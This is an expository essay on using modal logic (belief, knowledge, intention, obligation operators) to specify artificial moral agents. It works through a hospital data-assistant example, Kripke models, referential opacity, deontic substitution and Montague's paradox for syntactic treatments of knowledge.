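# Modal logic as a specification language for artificial agents that hold beliefs, intentions and obligations

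## What the specification of a moral agent has to express

Modal logic deals with expressions such as "it is necessary that", "agent i believes that" and "it is obligatory that". Each of these is a modal operator, which turns one sentence into another, and the truth value of the first sentence does not determine that of the second. Strictly, modal logic covers only necessity and possibility, but the name is also used for a family of systems that includes logics of belief, time and obligation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Modal Logic*). Philosophers started the field, and since the 1970s computer scientists have worked on it just as hard. They use it, among other things, to write specifications, which state precisely how a system should behave and are separate from the program that produces the behaviour. Some researchers want to specify moral behaviour in this way, by stating what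 an artificial agent should believe, what it should intend and what it ought to do.

### The hospital data assistant

Vincent Wiegel and Jan van den Berg worked together at Delft University of Technology on artificial agents with some capacity for moral reasoning. Their example is a software agent that looks after a patient's medical data in a hospital. If the patient's health changes, the agent must tell the patient's doctor. It must not give the insurer private data, and it must not lie.

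The rule about the doctor already involves a belief of the assistant, a duty of the assistant and the doctor's knowledge. The assistant can respond to a change in health only once it believes the change has happened, say because a new blood test has arrived. Its duty is then to make sure the doctor knows, since a message to a dead mailbox does not help the patient. A programmer might go straight from the rules to code that sends a message to one address on a given event and blocks another address, but that code might not express these conditions.

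The rule about the insurer forbids the assistant to bring it about that the insurer knows certain things, and the word "private" complicates it further. *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics* (van den Hoven and Lokhorst, 2002) spells out such a privacy rule. If Peter does not have a piece of information about John, he may not acquire it without John's consent. If he does have it, he may not process it or pass it on without John's consent. Peter's permissions therefore depend on what information he already has and whether John has consented.

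Lying is the hardest of the three to reduce to events. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she believes to be false and intends her hearer to believe it. An assistant that passes on a mistaken laboratory value in good faith has not lied. If, in order to mislead, it passes on a value it believes is wrong, on many accounts it has lied even if the value is correct. So a complete log of which statements were true and which were false would not show whether the assistant had lied.

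Van den Hoven and Lokhorst found the same mixture throughout the ethics of computing. Their examples include the obligation to see to it that others know something, the permission to let someone know, the duty to prevent people from believing falsehoods, and the right to remain ignorant. They sort the concepts involved into deontic notions (obligation, permission, prohibition), epistemic notions (knowledge and belief) and action. They do not list intention, which is needed to express the rule against lying.

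In his 2007 doctoral thesis, *SophoLab*, Wiegel gives a longer list. He says moral discourse presupposes agents that hold beliefs, form intentions, act, interact with other agents, reason (including about their own reasoning), stay logically consistent, and can rank one action or situation above another. He requires his logic and his software to capture all of this. He also observes that people tend to judge an agent morally by what it could reasonably be expected to foresee, given the information it had or could have acquired. In the hospital case, an assistant that never received the blood test result has not failed the patient in the same way as one that withholds it.

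The case for a formal specification rests on scale, since a careful programmer could probably handle one patient, one doctor and one insurer without any special language. Wiegel counts twenty people who handle an application for a mortgage with life insurance, from the financial adviser to the notary's assistant. The medical details alone pass through the insurer's medical staff, the applicant's general practitioner, a laboratory and the insurer's physician. The application involves at least four sets of information, each with its own legal, company and moral rules. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst likewise argue that the reasoning may be trivial for any one person in a large organisation but far too complex for anyone to grasp for the organisation as a whole.

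### Specifying, running and verifying

Wiegel draws on the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Joseph Halpern to distinguish three uses of logic in software engineering. In specification, a designer uses it to write down for a programmer what the assistant should do. In implementation, it is part of the running system. Either the assistant stores formulas and derives its next action from them, or a compiler turns the formulas into code. In validation, somebody uses it to check the finished program against what the designer asked for.

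The distinction matters because an objection to one use may not apply to the others. If a computer takes too long to draw conclusions from modal formulas, that is a serious problem for an assistant that has to draw them before it answers a doctor, but a much smaller one for a designer who spends a week on twenty formulas. Halpern, whom Wiegel quotes, makes a similar argument against John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who wanted robots to reason in a formal logic. Halpern replies that people hardly ever decide how to act by formal deduction, and that robots should use whatever helps them decide. He thinks logic is useful to the people who design the robots and need to reason about them. Wiegel agrees, and uses modal logic mainly to specify. Specification is the subject here too, though a specification is of little use if nobody can build from it or check a system against it.

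### First-order logic, the standard alternative

Most logic courses teach first-order logic, so anyone who proposes another language should explain why. First-order logic has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, a sign for identity, the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and connectives such as "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→). If Has(a, r) means "a has record r", then ∀x(Insurer(x) → ¬Has(x, r)) means that no insurer has record r.

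The connectives of first-order logic are truth-functional, so whether "A and B" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true. Identity permits substitution: if a and b are the same thing, replacing "a" with "b" in any formula leaves its truth value unchanged. A predicate takes names of objects as its arguments, never sentences. Has(a, r) is well formed, but Believes(a, Has(b, r)) is not, because Has(b, r) is a sentence and does not name anything. So first-order logic can state precisely who has which record, but it is less obvious how it should state what the assistant believes about that.

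### Possible worlds and accessibility

A modal operator attaches directly to a sentence. If p is a sentence, so are B_i p (agent i believes that p), K_i p (agent i knows that p), I_i p (agent i intends that p), [i stit p] (agent i sees to it that p) and Op (it is obligatory that p). Permission and prohibition are defined in terms of obligation. Pp (it is permitted that p) is short for ¬O¬p, and Fp (it is forbidden that p) is short for O¬p.

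What makes a sentence like B_i p true? The answer that has dominated since the 1950s treats the operator as a quantifier over possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, although the name is grander than it needs to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out that a "world" can equally well be a situation, a stage of a process, a state of information or just a point in a graph. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, one accessibility relation for each operator, and an assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences at each world. Connectives work inside each world as they always do. With □ standing for any of the operators B_i, K_i, I_i and O, and R for the accessibility relation that belongs to it, the truth clause is:

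□φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v that is accessible from w by R.

For belief, the accessible worlds are those compatible with everything the agent believes, and for obligation they are those in which things are as they ought to be. Agency is harder to treat this way, and the stit operator has its own truth clause.

Here is a model with four worlds, of which w1 is the actual world. Let p be "the doctor has the new test result" and q be "the insurer has the new test result".

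| World | p | q | Accessible for B_i | Accessible for O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | false | false | w2, w3 | w2 |
| w2 | true | false | w2, w3 | w2 |
| w3 | true | true | w2, w3 | w2 |
| w4 | false | true | w2, w3 | w2 |

At w1 the doctor does not have the result, perhaps because the message bounced. The assistant's belief arrows lead from w1 to w2 and w3. Since p is true at both, B_i p is true at w1, and the assistant wrongly believes that the doctor has the result. Its belief arrows never lead back to w1, so it has ruled out the world it is actually in. B_i q is false at w1 because q is false at w2, and B_i ¬q is false at w1 because q is true at w3, so the assistant has no opinion about the insurer.

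To evaluate obligations at w1, we only need to check w2, where p is true and q is false. Op and O¬q are therefore both true at w1, which means that the doctor ought to have the result and the insurer ought not to. Operators can also be nested. For example, B_i Op is true at w1 because Op is true at w2 and w3. So the assistant believes that the doctor ought to have the result and also that the doctor has it. It wrongly believes that it has done its duty, so it will presumably not send the message again. A designer has to be able to describe situations like this.

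The model also shows why these operators are not truth-functional. At w1, p and q are both false, but Op and B_i p are true while Oq and B_i q are false, which no truth table for O or B_i could produce.

Each operator here has its own relation, and the nested formula makes sense because both relations are defined over the same worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* opens with Dana Scott's 1970 complaint that concentrating on systems with a single operator was "one of the biggest mistakes of all in modal logic". Scott thought that obligation yields nothing of philosophical significance until one combines it with time, necessity and other operators, and every rule of the hospital assistant does need more than one operator.

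According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and logicians now read K_i φ as "φ holds according to the agent's information" and B_i φ as "φ holds according to the best of that information", rather than taking these operators to model real knowledge and belief. This weaker reading arguably suits a data assistant better, since it doesn't commit the designer to a view about machine minds.

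### Five axioms

Some modal formulas come out true in every Kripke model, whatever the arrows look like. The best known of them is the axiom K. Together with ordinary propositional logic and the rule of necessitation (if φ is provable, so is □φ) it gives the weakest of the usual systems, which is also called K. Stronger systems add axioms, and each of the usual ones corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation. K and the four most common additions are these:

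| Axiom | Condition on accessibility | Belief | Knowledge | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | none | An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ | The same for what it knows | If φ ought to hold, and "if φ then ψ" ought to hold, then ψ ought to hold |
| D: □φ → ¬□¬φ | serial: from every world at least one world is accessible | No agent believes both φ and ¬φ | No agent knows both φ and ¬φ | Whatever is obligatory is permitted |
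| T: □φ → φ | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | Every belief is true (unwanted) | Whatever an agent knows is true | Whatever ought to be so is so (unwanted) |
| 4: □φ → □□φ | transitive: if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w | An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ | An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ | Whatever is obligatory ought to be obligatory |
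| 5: ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v | An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not | An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not | Whatever is not obligatory ought not to be obligatory |

The belief axioms 4 and D each correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation. For 4, the condition is transitivity. Suppose that accessibility is transitive and that □p is true at w. Any world two steps from w is then also one step from w, so p is true there, and therefore □□p is true at w. If accessibility is not transitive, there are worlds w, v and u such that v is accessible from w and u from v, but u is not accessible from w. If p is true at exactly the worlds accessible from w, then □p is true at w. But p is false at u, so □p is false at v and □□p is false at w, and 4 fails. The argument for D is simpler. If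 no world is accessible from w, then "φ is true at every accessible world" holds trivially for every φ, contradictions included, and an agent at w believes everything. Seriality rules this out by requiring that at least one world be accessible from every world.

Axiom T separates knowledge from belief. In the model above, w1 is not accessible from itself for B_i, so the assistant's belief can be false there. Nor is w1 accessible from itself for O, so an obligation can go unmet there. A logic of obligation would have little point if obligations could not go unmet.

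The usual package for belief is K, D, 4 and 5, or KD45 for short. For knowledge it is K, T, 4 and 5, known as S5. Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, has just K and D. The belief arrows in the four-world model satisfy KD45. Its obligation arrows satisfy D, as they should. (They also happen to satisfy 4 and 5, which is an accident of so small a model.)

Choosing a package is a substantive decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example by Halpern, Samet and Segev, which has three worlds, u1, u2 and u3, with p false only at u3. The belief arrows run from u1 to itself, from u2 to itself and from u3 to u2, so the agent believes p everywhere. If knowledge is simply true belief, the agent knows p at u1 and u2. If knowledge instead has its own relation, formed by making the belief arrows reflexive and symmetric, then u2 and u3 are accessible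 from each other and the agent knows p only at u1. Axiom 5 holds under the second definition but fails under the first. At u3 the agent's belief is false, so on the true-belief definition it does not know p, yet it believes that it does and so cannot know that it does not. A hospital that wants its assistant to release data only to people whom it knows to be the patient's doctors would have to specify which definition of knowledge it means.

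### Where the operators came from

Logicians worked out the operators separately. Georg Henrik von Wright's paper "Deontic Logic" (1951) founded the modern logic of obligation. Ernst Mally had made a first attempt in the 1920s, and van den Hoven and Lokhorst's estimate in 2002 that the field was 75 years old dates it from then. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the modern logic of knowledge (K_i) and belief (B_i). The semantics is named after Saul Kripke, who published it in papers of 1959 and 1963. Stig Kanger had arrived at it in 1957, and Hintikka too made accessibility central; the Encyclopedia.com article *Modal Logic* attributes Kripke's greater influence to the clarity and mathematical maturity of his papers. Around 1990 computer scientists began to build logics for whole agents. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991)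 combined belief and intention with time, and drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, now known as the belief-desire-intention or BDI account. Wiegel found that BDI lacked obligation and action for his purposes, so he took both from van den Hoven and Lokhorst, whose deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL) of 2002 puts O, K_i, B_i and the stit operator into one language. They noted that logicians had hardly studied formulas that mix these operators.

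### Wiegel's case against first-order logic

Wiegel calls modal logic "a natural choice" for agents that have intentions. It already has branches for belief, intention and obligation, it brings rigour to loosely defined moral concepts, and its formulas are closer to a programming language than English is. Munindar Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, similarly calls knowledge and intentions natural primitives for specifying agents, provided someone first defines them rigorously.

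First-order logic is rigorous too, however, and at least as close to a programming language, so these advantages do not decide between the two. Wiegel also admits that modal logic has costs of its own. One has to choose among systems such as S4 and S5, for instance, and to decide whether new information may overturn old conclusions. He sidesteps such questions by using the notation informally, without committing himself to a set of axioms. His argument against first-order logic itself takes up one paragraph and gives three reasons. Each is a claim to test:

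1. Readability. The same propositions are much harder to read in first-order logic, and more cumbersome to construct. If this were the only reason, the choice would be one of convenience.
2. Truth-functionality and opacity. Classical logic is truth-functional and belief is not: whether somebody believes that lying is forbidden does not depend only on whether lying is forbidden. Wiegel adds that replacing "lying" with an equivalent expression may not preserve the meaning of the sentence. This is referential opacity, the failure of a context to allow one name of a thing to be replaced by another name of the same thing. He runs the two points together, but they are separate, and a reply to one may not answer the other.
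3. Syntax. Anyone who tries to write statements about belief or obligation in first-order logic easily runs into syntactical problems. Wiegel gives no example. *Representing Intentional Notions*, part of a survey of agent theories that Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings published in 1995, identifies the obstacle as the one in Believes(a, Has(b, r)): a formula stands where the grammar requires a term.

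## Why equals cannot be swapped inside a belief or a duty

Like Wiegel, Wooldridge and Jennings merge the argument from truth-functionality with the argument from opacity. In *Representing Intentional Notions*, they remark that belief is not truth-functional and conclude from this that substituting equivalents inside a belief may change the meaning. That conclusion does not follow, and only opacity is a reason against writing belief as a predicate.

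### Belief has no truth table

The argument from truth-functionality has two premises:

1. If belief is truth-functional, the truth value of B_i p depends only on the truth value of p. An agent that believes one true sentence then believes every true sentence.
2. The agent believes some true sentences and not others. Say the patient has a high potassium level and a cracked rib. The laboratory has sent its result, so the assistant believes that the potassium is high. Radiology has sent nothing, so the assistant has no belief about the rib.

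Belief is therefore not truth-functional. The second premise would be false only for an agent that believed every truth or none, and nobody will build a hospital assistant that way.

The conclusion only rules out adding "the assistant believes that" to first-order logic as another connective like "not" and "and". First-order logic also has predicates, which don't have truth tables. Has(a, r), for example, has no truth table because a is an insurer and r is a record, and neither is true or false. If the designer could find some object for the assistant to believe, and wrote a two-place predicate for believing it, the first premise would not apply.

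### Two names for one thing

The argument from opacity does apply to predicates, because it depends on the substitution rule for identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* applies this rule to a belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent. By substitution, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly, although she would deny it.

The standard example in computer science, in the notation of *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, is Bel(Janine, Father(Zeus, Cronos)), which means that Janine believes Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so substitution yields Bel(Janine, Father(Jupiter, Cronos)), even if Janine has never heard of Jupiter. But this formula also has the same grammatical fault as Believes(a, Has(b, r)), so a defender of first-order logic might hope that fixing the grammar will solve the substitution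 problem too.

A truth-functional operator cannot be opaque. Swapping two names for the same thing inside an ordinary sentence does not change that sentence's truth value, so it does not change the truth value of the longer sentence formed with the operator. An operator that is not truth-functional might still allow such swaps, and some philosophers think "it is obligatory that" is one of these.

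### Pat, Mike and Mary

McCarthy's example separates opacity from the problem of grammar. McCarthy (2000), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, a paper he first published in 1979, supposes that Pat knows Mike's telephone number and that Mary has the same number as Mike. Pat has no idea that they share a telephone. A naive first-order version runs like this:

1. knows(pat, telephone(mike))
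2. telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)
3. Therefore, knows(pat, telephone(mary))

Every line is grammatical, because telephone(mike) is a term and names a number. The step to line 3 correctly uses the substitution rule, yet lines 1 and 2 are true and line 3 is false.

The rule is valid for dialling. If Pat dialled Mike's number, and it is also Mary's, then Pat dialled Mary's number, whether or not Pat realised it. McCarthy takes this contrast between knowing and dialling from Gottlob Frege, who argued in 1892 that a phrase can contribute different things to different sentences. On one reading of Frege, "Mike's telephone number" stands for the number itself after "dialled" and for a concept of the number after "knows". The naive predicate relates Pat to the number in both cases, so it cannot distinguish knowing 333-3333 as Mike's number from knowing it as Mary's.

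In a hospital, the same mistake could lead to an accusation. Suppose the patient's doctor, Dr Visser, is also the insurer's medical adviser, but nobody has told the assistant. The assistant sends her a blood result, believing that the recipient is the patient's doctor. If the designer has written belief about recipients as a naive predicate, anyone who checks the logs can derive that the assistant believed it was writing to the insurer's adviser. It would then seem to have knowingly broken the privacy rule, even though it did not know about her second job.

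### Concepts as objects

McCarthy keeps first-order logic and the substitution rule, and adds concepts of Mike and of his number as objects alongside Mike and the number themselves. He writes concepts with a capital letter, so "mike" names the man and "Mike" names a concept of him. The function telephone maps a person to a number, and Telephone maps a concept of a person to a concept of that person's number. Another function, denot, maps a concept to the thing it is a concept of.

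Know(Pat, Telephone Mike) is then a term, and it names the proposition that Pat knows Mike's number. To assert the proposition, one puts the predicate "true" in front of it:

true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)

The fact that Mary and Mike share a number becomes:

true Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike)

This formula means that the two concepts have the same denotation. The stronger statement that they are the same concept, Telephone Mary = Telephone Mike, is false. Only that statement would let us substitute Telephone Mary for Telephone Mike after Know. So the false conclusion does not follow, even though the substitution rule holds without exception.

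To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, one needs the extra premise that Pat knows the numbers are equal, along with suitable axioms about knowledge. McCarthy restricts swapping only in what is known. Any concept of Pat can stand in the first place of Know, which identifies the knower, because Pat knows the same things under any name.

Because propositions are objects, one can contain another. Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)) is the proposition that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number. McCarthy uses a separate function, K, for knowing that a proposition is true.

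McCarthy does not settle what a concept is, and he says that a reader who is nervous about this will "have to remain nervous". He wants a notation in which a program can reason about who knows what. To telephone somebody, for example, a program must reason about who has the number. He calls the paper preliminary and gives no complete set of axioms. He also reports Lewis Creary's finding that the formalism could not express every reading of "Pat knows that Mike knows what Joan last asserted". McCarthy suspected that doing so required concepts of concepts.

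The notation gets more complicated when a proposition contains a quantifier, as in "all Mike's children have his telephone number". The variable in such a proposition must be an object, so McCarthy introduces "inner variables", which are constants in the surrounding logic. He "reluctantly" uses possible worlds to give them values, and was not very confident of this part.

### The same example in modal logic

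Halpern, replying to McCarthy in 1999, leaves the objects alone and uses a modal operator. "Pat knows Mike's number" becomes:

∃x K_Pat(tel(Mike) = x)

In words, there is some number x such that Pat knows that Mike's number is x. The corresponding formula for Mary does not follow from this and tel(Mike) = tel(Mary), and a countermodel proves it. Two worlds are enough. Let w1 be the actual world, and let both worlds be accessible from each for K_Pat, so that Pat cannot tell which of them is actual:

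| World | tel(Mike) | tel(Mary) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 333-3333 | 333-3333 |
| w2 | 333-3333 | 444-4444 |

Mike's number is 333-3333 in both worlds, so there is a number that Pat knows to be Mike's. Mary's number differs between the worlds, so there is no number that Pat knows to be hers. The equation tel(Mike) = tel(Mary) is true at w1 but false at w2, and the truth of a formula that begins with K_Pat depends on both worlds.

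If Pat learned that Mike and Mary share a number, w2 would drop out and the conclusion would follow. McCarthy's theory requires the same extra premise, as a comparison shows:

| | Concepts as objects | First-order modal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Pat knows Mike's number | true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike) | ∃x K_Pat(tel(Mike) = x) |
| The numbers are the same | true Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike) | tel(Mary) = tel(Mike) |
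| Extra premise needed to conclude that Pat knows Mary's number | true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike)), with axioms about knowledge | K_Pat(tel(Mary) = tel(Mike)) |
| Where equals may be swapped | Everywhere | Everywhere outside an operator; inside one, only between terms that keep their reference from world to world |

McCarthy adds a second set of objects, while Halpern restricts a rule. Halpern's formula also relies on "quantifying in", which McCarthy wanted to avoid. In *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, McCarthy (1997) had considered a similar formula and remarked that the quantifying in it required was "likely to be a nuisance".

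### Quantifying in

Quantifying in means putting a quantifier outside an operator and the variable it binds inside. In the model above, K_Pat ∃x(tel(Mary) = x) is true at w1, since Mary has a number in both worlds and Pat knows that she has one. The formula that quantifies in, ∃x K_Pat(tel(Mary) = x), is false there, since Pat does not know which number it is.

Philosophers call a belief or a piece of knowledge de dicto (about what is said) if the quantifier is inside the operator, and de re (about a thing) if it is outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates de dicto belief with "Sally believes that someone is happy" and de re belief with "Someone is such that Sally believes that he is happy". The designer of a hospital assistant needs both forms. An assistant that believes only that some doctor is on call has a de dicto belief,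 and cannot use it to decide whom to message. To send the message, it needs a de re belief about a particular doctor, that she is on call.

W. V. Quine's 1956 paper *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* illustrates the distinction with two ways in which Witold might wish for a president. Either there is a particular person whom Witold wishes to be president, or he wishes only that the country had a president. Expressing the first wish requires quantifying into it, which Quine called "a dubious business".

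Quine's example is a man named Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he does not take for a spy. Unknown to Ralph, both are Bernard J. Ortcutt. If there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, it is Ortcutt. But Ralph believes this of Ortcutt under one description and not under another, and a variable stands for the man without any description. "Ralph believes that x is a spy" therefore seems to be neither true nor false of the man himself. Quine raised the same difficulty about necessity. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets, then counted as nine, is not. *Quantifying In*, by Kaplan, reports that Quine thought it flatly improper to quantify into such a context.

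The usual answer depends on possible worlds, which Quine did not use. Girle (2010), in *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality*, notes that the index of Quine's *Word and Object* has no entry for them or for Kripke. In a Kripke model, a variable has the same object as its value at every world. So "Pat knows that Mike's number is x" is true of 333-3333 itself if that number is Mike's at every accessible world, and false of it otherwise. A term that also names the same object at every world is called rigid. Numerals are rigid, but "the number of planets" is not. Equals can be swapped inside an operator if both terms are rigid, because an equation between rigid terms that is true at one world is true at all of them.

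This answer works well for necessity and for telephone numbers, but not for every proper name in a logic of belief. *Are Modal Contexts Opaque?* points out that Quine's planetary example depends on a description, whereas substitution inside belief also fails for plain names. Kristine may believe that Augustus was a Roman emperor without believing that Octavian was, although they are the same man. If both names were rigid, "Augustus is Octavian" would be true at every world, and Kristine could not fail to believe it. So a designer who gives Dr Visser two login names and makes both rigid assumes that the assistant knows they belong to one person. The referent of at least one name has to vary from world to world to avoid this assumption.

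Ralph's case is harder because the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are two different people in every world compatible with his beliefs. The formula ∃x B_Ralph Spy(x) has no truth value until we specify which of them is Ortcutt in those worlds, and the truth clause for B_Ralph does not specify this.

McCarthy can state the facts without it. Ralph has two concepts, P1 and P2, which both denote Ortcutt, and he believes the propositions Isspy P1 and Not Isspy P2. For numbers, McCarthy's counterpart of rigid terms is a function that maps each number to a standard concept of it. He can then write that Kepler did not know that the number of planets is composite, although Kepler knew this of nine, which was in fact the number of planets. But choosing a standard concept of a person requires the same decision again. McCarthy lets "Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy" depend on a "suitable"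 mapping from people to concepts, and he admits that it is not obvious how to treat knowing a person.

In practice, a hospital can stipulate, for example, that the assistant knows who somebody is if it knows that person's number in the staff register. This rule is reasonable for sending messages, but the designer has to choose a rule in either formalism.

### Is a duty opaque too?

Obligation, like belief, is not truth-functional, but it does not obviously block the substitution of equals. Parent and Pichler (2025), in *Extensionality vs Intensionality*, argue that equals can be swapped inside an obligation. If the Pope ought to bless the pregnant woman, and Jose is the Pope, then Jose ought to bless her. If Marie is the pregnant woman, then the Pope ought to bless Marie. They quote Hector-Neri Castañeda's remark that a man's obligations are his "regardless of his characterizations". The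 web essay *Simple Quantified Deontic Logic* criticizes logicians for assuming the opposite almost without argument.

Paul McNamara gave Parent and Pichler an apparent counterexample to their principle. Suppose that Jose is Pope only because he rigged the election, and that Joey won the most votes. Then it ought to be that Joey is the Pope. Since Jose is the Pope, substitution gives the absurd result that it ought to be that Joey is Jose. Parent and Pichler reply that "the Pope" is used in two different ways. In "Jose is the Pope" it refers to a particular man, whereas in "it ought to be that Joey is the Pope" it describes an office, and their principle covers only descriptions used in the first way.

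The reply is fair, but it weakens the contrast with belief. Someone who knows Clark Kent's secret can say that Lois believes Clark can fly, using "Clark" only to pick out the man. Belief and duty therefore both have a reading that allows substitution. We usually need that reading for duty, because we have to know who the people actually were to decide whom the assistant has wronged. For belief we usually need the other reading, because we predict what the assistant will do from its beliefs under its own descriptions.

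A transparent "ought" also has a technical problem, which Lou Goble discovered. Combined with the usual principles of deontic logic, it makes everything that is true obligatory. Suppose the insurer has got hold of the patient's record, and grant for the sake of argument that the patient necessarily exists:

1. The insurer has the record.
2. It ought to be that the patient exists. (In the usual systems, whatever is necessary is obligatory.)
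3. The patient is identical with the one person who is the patient and is such that the insurer has the record. (This odd description fits the patient because line 1 is true.)
4. It ought to be that the one person who is the patient and is such that the insurer has the record exists. (From lines 2 and 3, by substitution.)
5. It ought to be that the insurer has the record. (Line 4 describes a situation that logically requires the insurer to have it, and what an obligatory situation logically requires is obligatory too.)

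Axiom D then implies the converse, that everything obligatory is true. If something false were obligatory, its negation would be true and therefore also obligatory, which contradicts D. "It is obligatory that p" would always have the same truth value as p, so obligation would be truth-functional and no duty could be broken.

Parent and Pichler, following Goble, block the last step. They evaluate an obligation in the best worlds, as usual, but names and descriptions keep the reference they have in the actual world. Line 4 then means only that the person who is actually the patient exists in the best worlds, and the insurer need not have the record there. This approach requires restricting the principle behind line 5 to inferences that remain valid when variables replace all names and descriptions. It also allows "it ought to be that the Pope is not the Pope" to make sense, as it should if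 Jose cheated.

Parent and Pichler's language also contains an opaque necessity operator. The terms are not rigid by themselves, and each operator determines whether they keep their actual reference. A moral agent seems to need a similar combination, with an opaque B_i and a transparent O. However, Parent and Pichler do not include belief, and they leave open whether their axioms are complete.

Dr Visser's case suggests why. The assistant ought to inform the patient's doctor and ought not to inform the insurer's adviser, and Dr Visser is both. If O is transparent, the assistant both ought and ought not to inform Dr Visser. Axiom D rules this out, so the designer learns that the rules conflict and must amend them. If O is opaque, the formulas are consistent, because the doctor and the adviser can be different people in the best worlds, but the assistant still can't follow both rules when they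 are the same person. The transparent reading looks more useful to me here, because it lets the designer find the conflict before the patient does.

The Pope examples concern names, but other logicians raise an objection about whole sentences. Svoboda reports that Glavaničová and others hold that even logically equivalent sentences cannot always replace one another after "ought". Whether they are right does not affect the case for swapping names.

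### What opacity rules out

Opacity rules out the naive predicate, which relates Pat directly to a number, but it does not show that belief requires a modal operator. McCarthy's theory blocks the false conclusion using only predicates and functions. He insists that an agent must reason with referentially opaque notions, but doubts that modal logic is the best way to formalise them, though he says he has no proof that it is inadequate. Wiegel's appeal to opacity therefore gives a designer a reason to abandon naive first-order notation, but does not yet favour the modal operator K_Pat over McCarthy's Know.

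McCarthy's way of doing without operators risks paradox. It treats propositions as objects, so an agent can have beliefs about any proposition, including propositions about its own beliefs. Richard Montague and David Kaplan had found paradoxes in theories of this general kind. McCarthy had not investigated whether plausible axioms would produce them in his theory, but he expected that somewhat unintuitive restrictions on the axioms would prevent them.

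## Belief as a predicate of sentences, and the paradoxes it invites

Wiegel's remaining objection to first-order logic was syntactic. Believes(i, Forbidden(lying)) is ungrammatical, as is Believes(a, Has(b, r)), because the second argument of Believes must be a term, and both expressions put a formula there.

McCarthy supplied a term by treating propositions as objects. The standard reply gives every sentence of the language a name, made by putting the sentence in quotation marks, and treats belief as a relation between an agent and a sentence:

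Believes(i, 'Forbidden(lying)')

A quotation names a sentence just as "i" names an agent, so a belief predicate can take both as arguments. Logicians call this a syntactic treatment of belief. They usually name sentences with numbers, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code formulas as numbers and describe operations on formulas in arithmetic.

Quotation also handles opacity. Perlis (1988) points out in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that a whole quotation is a single name. If telephone(mike) appears only inside the quotation marks, it does not occur in the formula as a term, so telephone(mary) cannot be substituted for it.

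### Believing everything the doctor said

Once sentences have names, variables can range over them. "The assistant believes everything the doctor told it" becomes:

∀x(Told(doctor, i, x) → Believes(i, x))

"The assistant ought to keep every promise it has made" becomes ∀x(Promised(i, x) → Ought(i, x)), where x names a sentence the assistant has promised to make true. The modal language introduced so far cannot state either rule directly, because B_i must be followed by a formula and x is a variable for objects. B_i x is as ungrammatical as Believes(i, Forbidden(lying)), so Wiegel's syntactic objection applies to modal logic too.

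A defender of operators could write a separate axiom for each possible message, such as "if the doctor told the assistant that the potassium is high, the assistant believes that the potassium is high". This may be enough for a fixed list of messages. But a list of axioms is not a formula, so the designer cannot negate it to record that the assistant doubts something the doctor told it, or put it inside another operator to record that the doctor believes the assistant trusts everything she says. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* gives a similar example, in which a user believes that a system utters only what it believes. Perlis wants an agent to be able to believe that one of its own beliefs is false, which he writes as ∃x(Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), and a cautious hospital assistant should probably believe this.

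### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 Richard Montague proved that a syntactic treatment of knowledge can be inconsistent. His proof uses axiom T, which now reads Know('φ') → φ for every sentence φ, and the rule of necessitation, which lets us infer Know('φ') once we have proved φ. It applies them to a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the assistant does not know δ".

It may look as if a designer could simply refuse to write δ. But δ arises from a kind of search-and-replace, as a simplified version of Perlis's construction illustrates. Let diag be a function that takes the name of a formula containing the variable y, replaces y in that formula with the formula's own name, and returns the name of the result. Let R(y) be the formula ¬Know(diag(y)). Now replace y with the name of R(y):

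δ = ¬Know(diag('R(y)'))

To work out diag('R(y)'), we take R(y) and replace y with 'R(y)'. The result is δ itself. So diag('R(y)') names δ, and δ is true exactly when the assistant does not know δ. The contradiction takes six lines:

1. δ ↔ ¬Know('δ') (by construction)
2. Know('δ') → δ (axiom T)
3. Know('δ') → ¬Know('δ') (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬Know('δ') (from 3, since a sentence that implies its own negation is false)
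5. δ (from 1 and 4)
6. Know('δ') (from 5, by necessitation)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The proof needs a language that has names for its own sentences and can describe substitution in them. Elementary arithmetic is enough, and so is a small set of functions for editing text. The proof does not use axiom 5. It also does not use axiom K, so it does not depend on the assistant drawing every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

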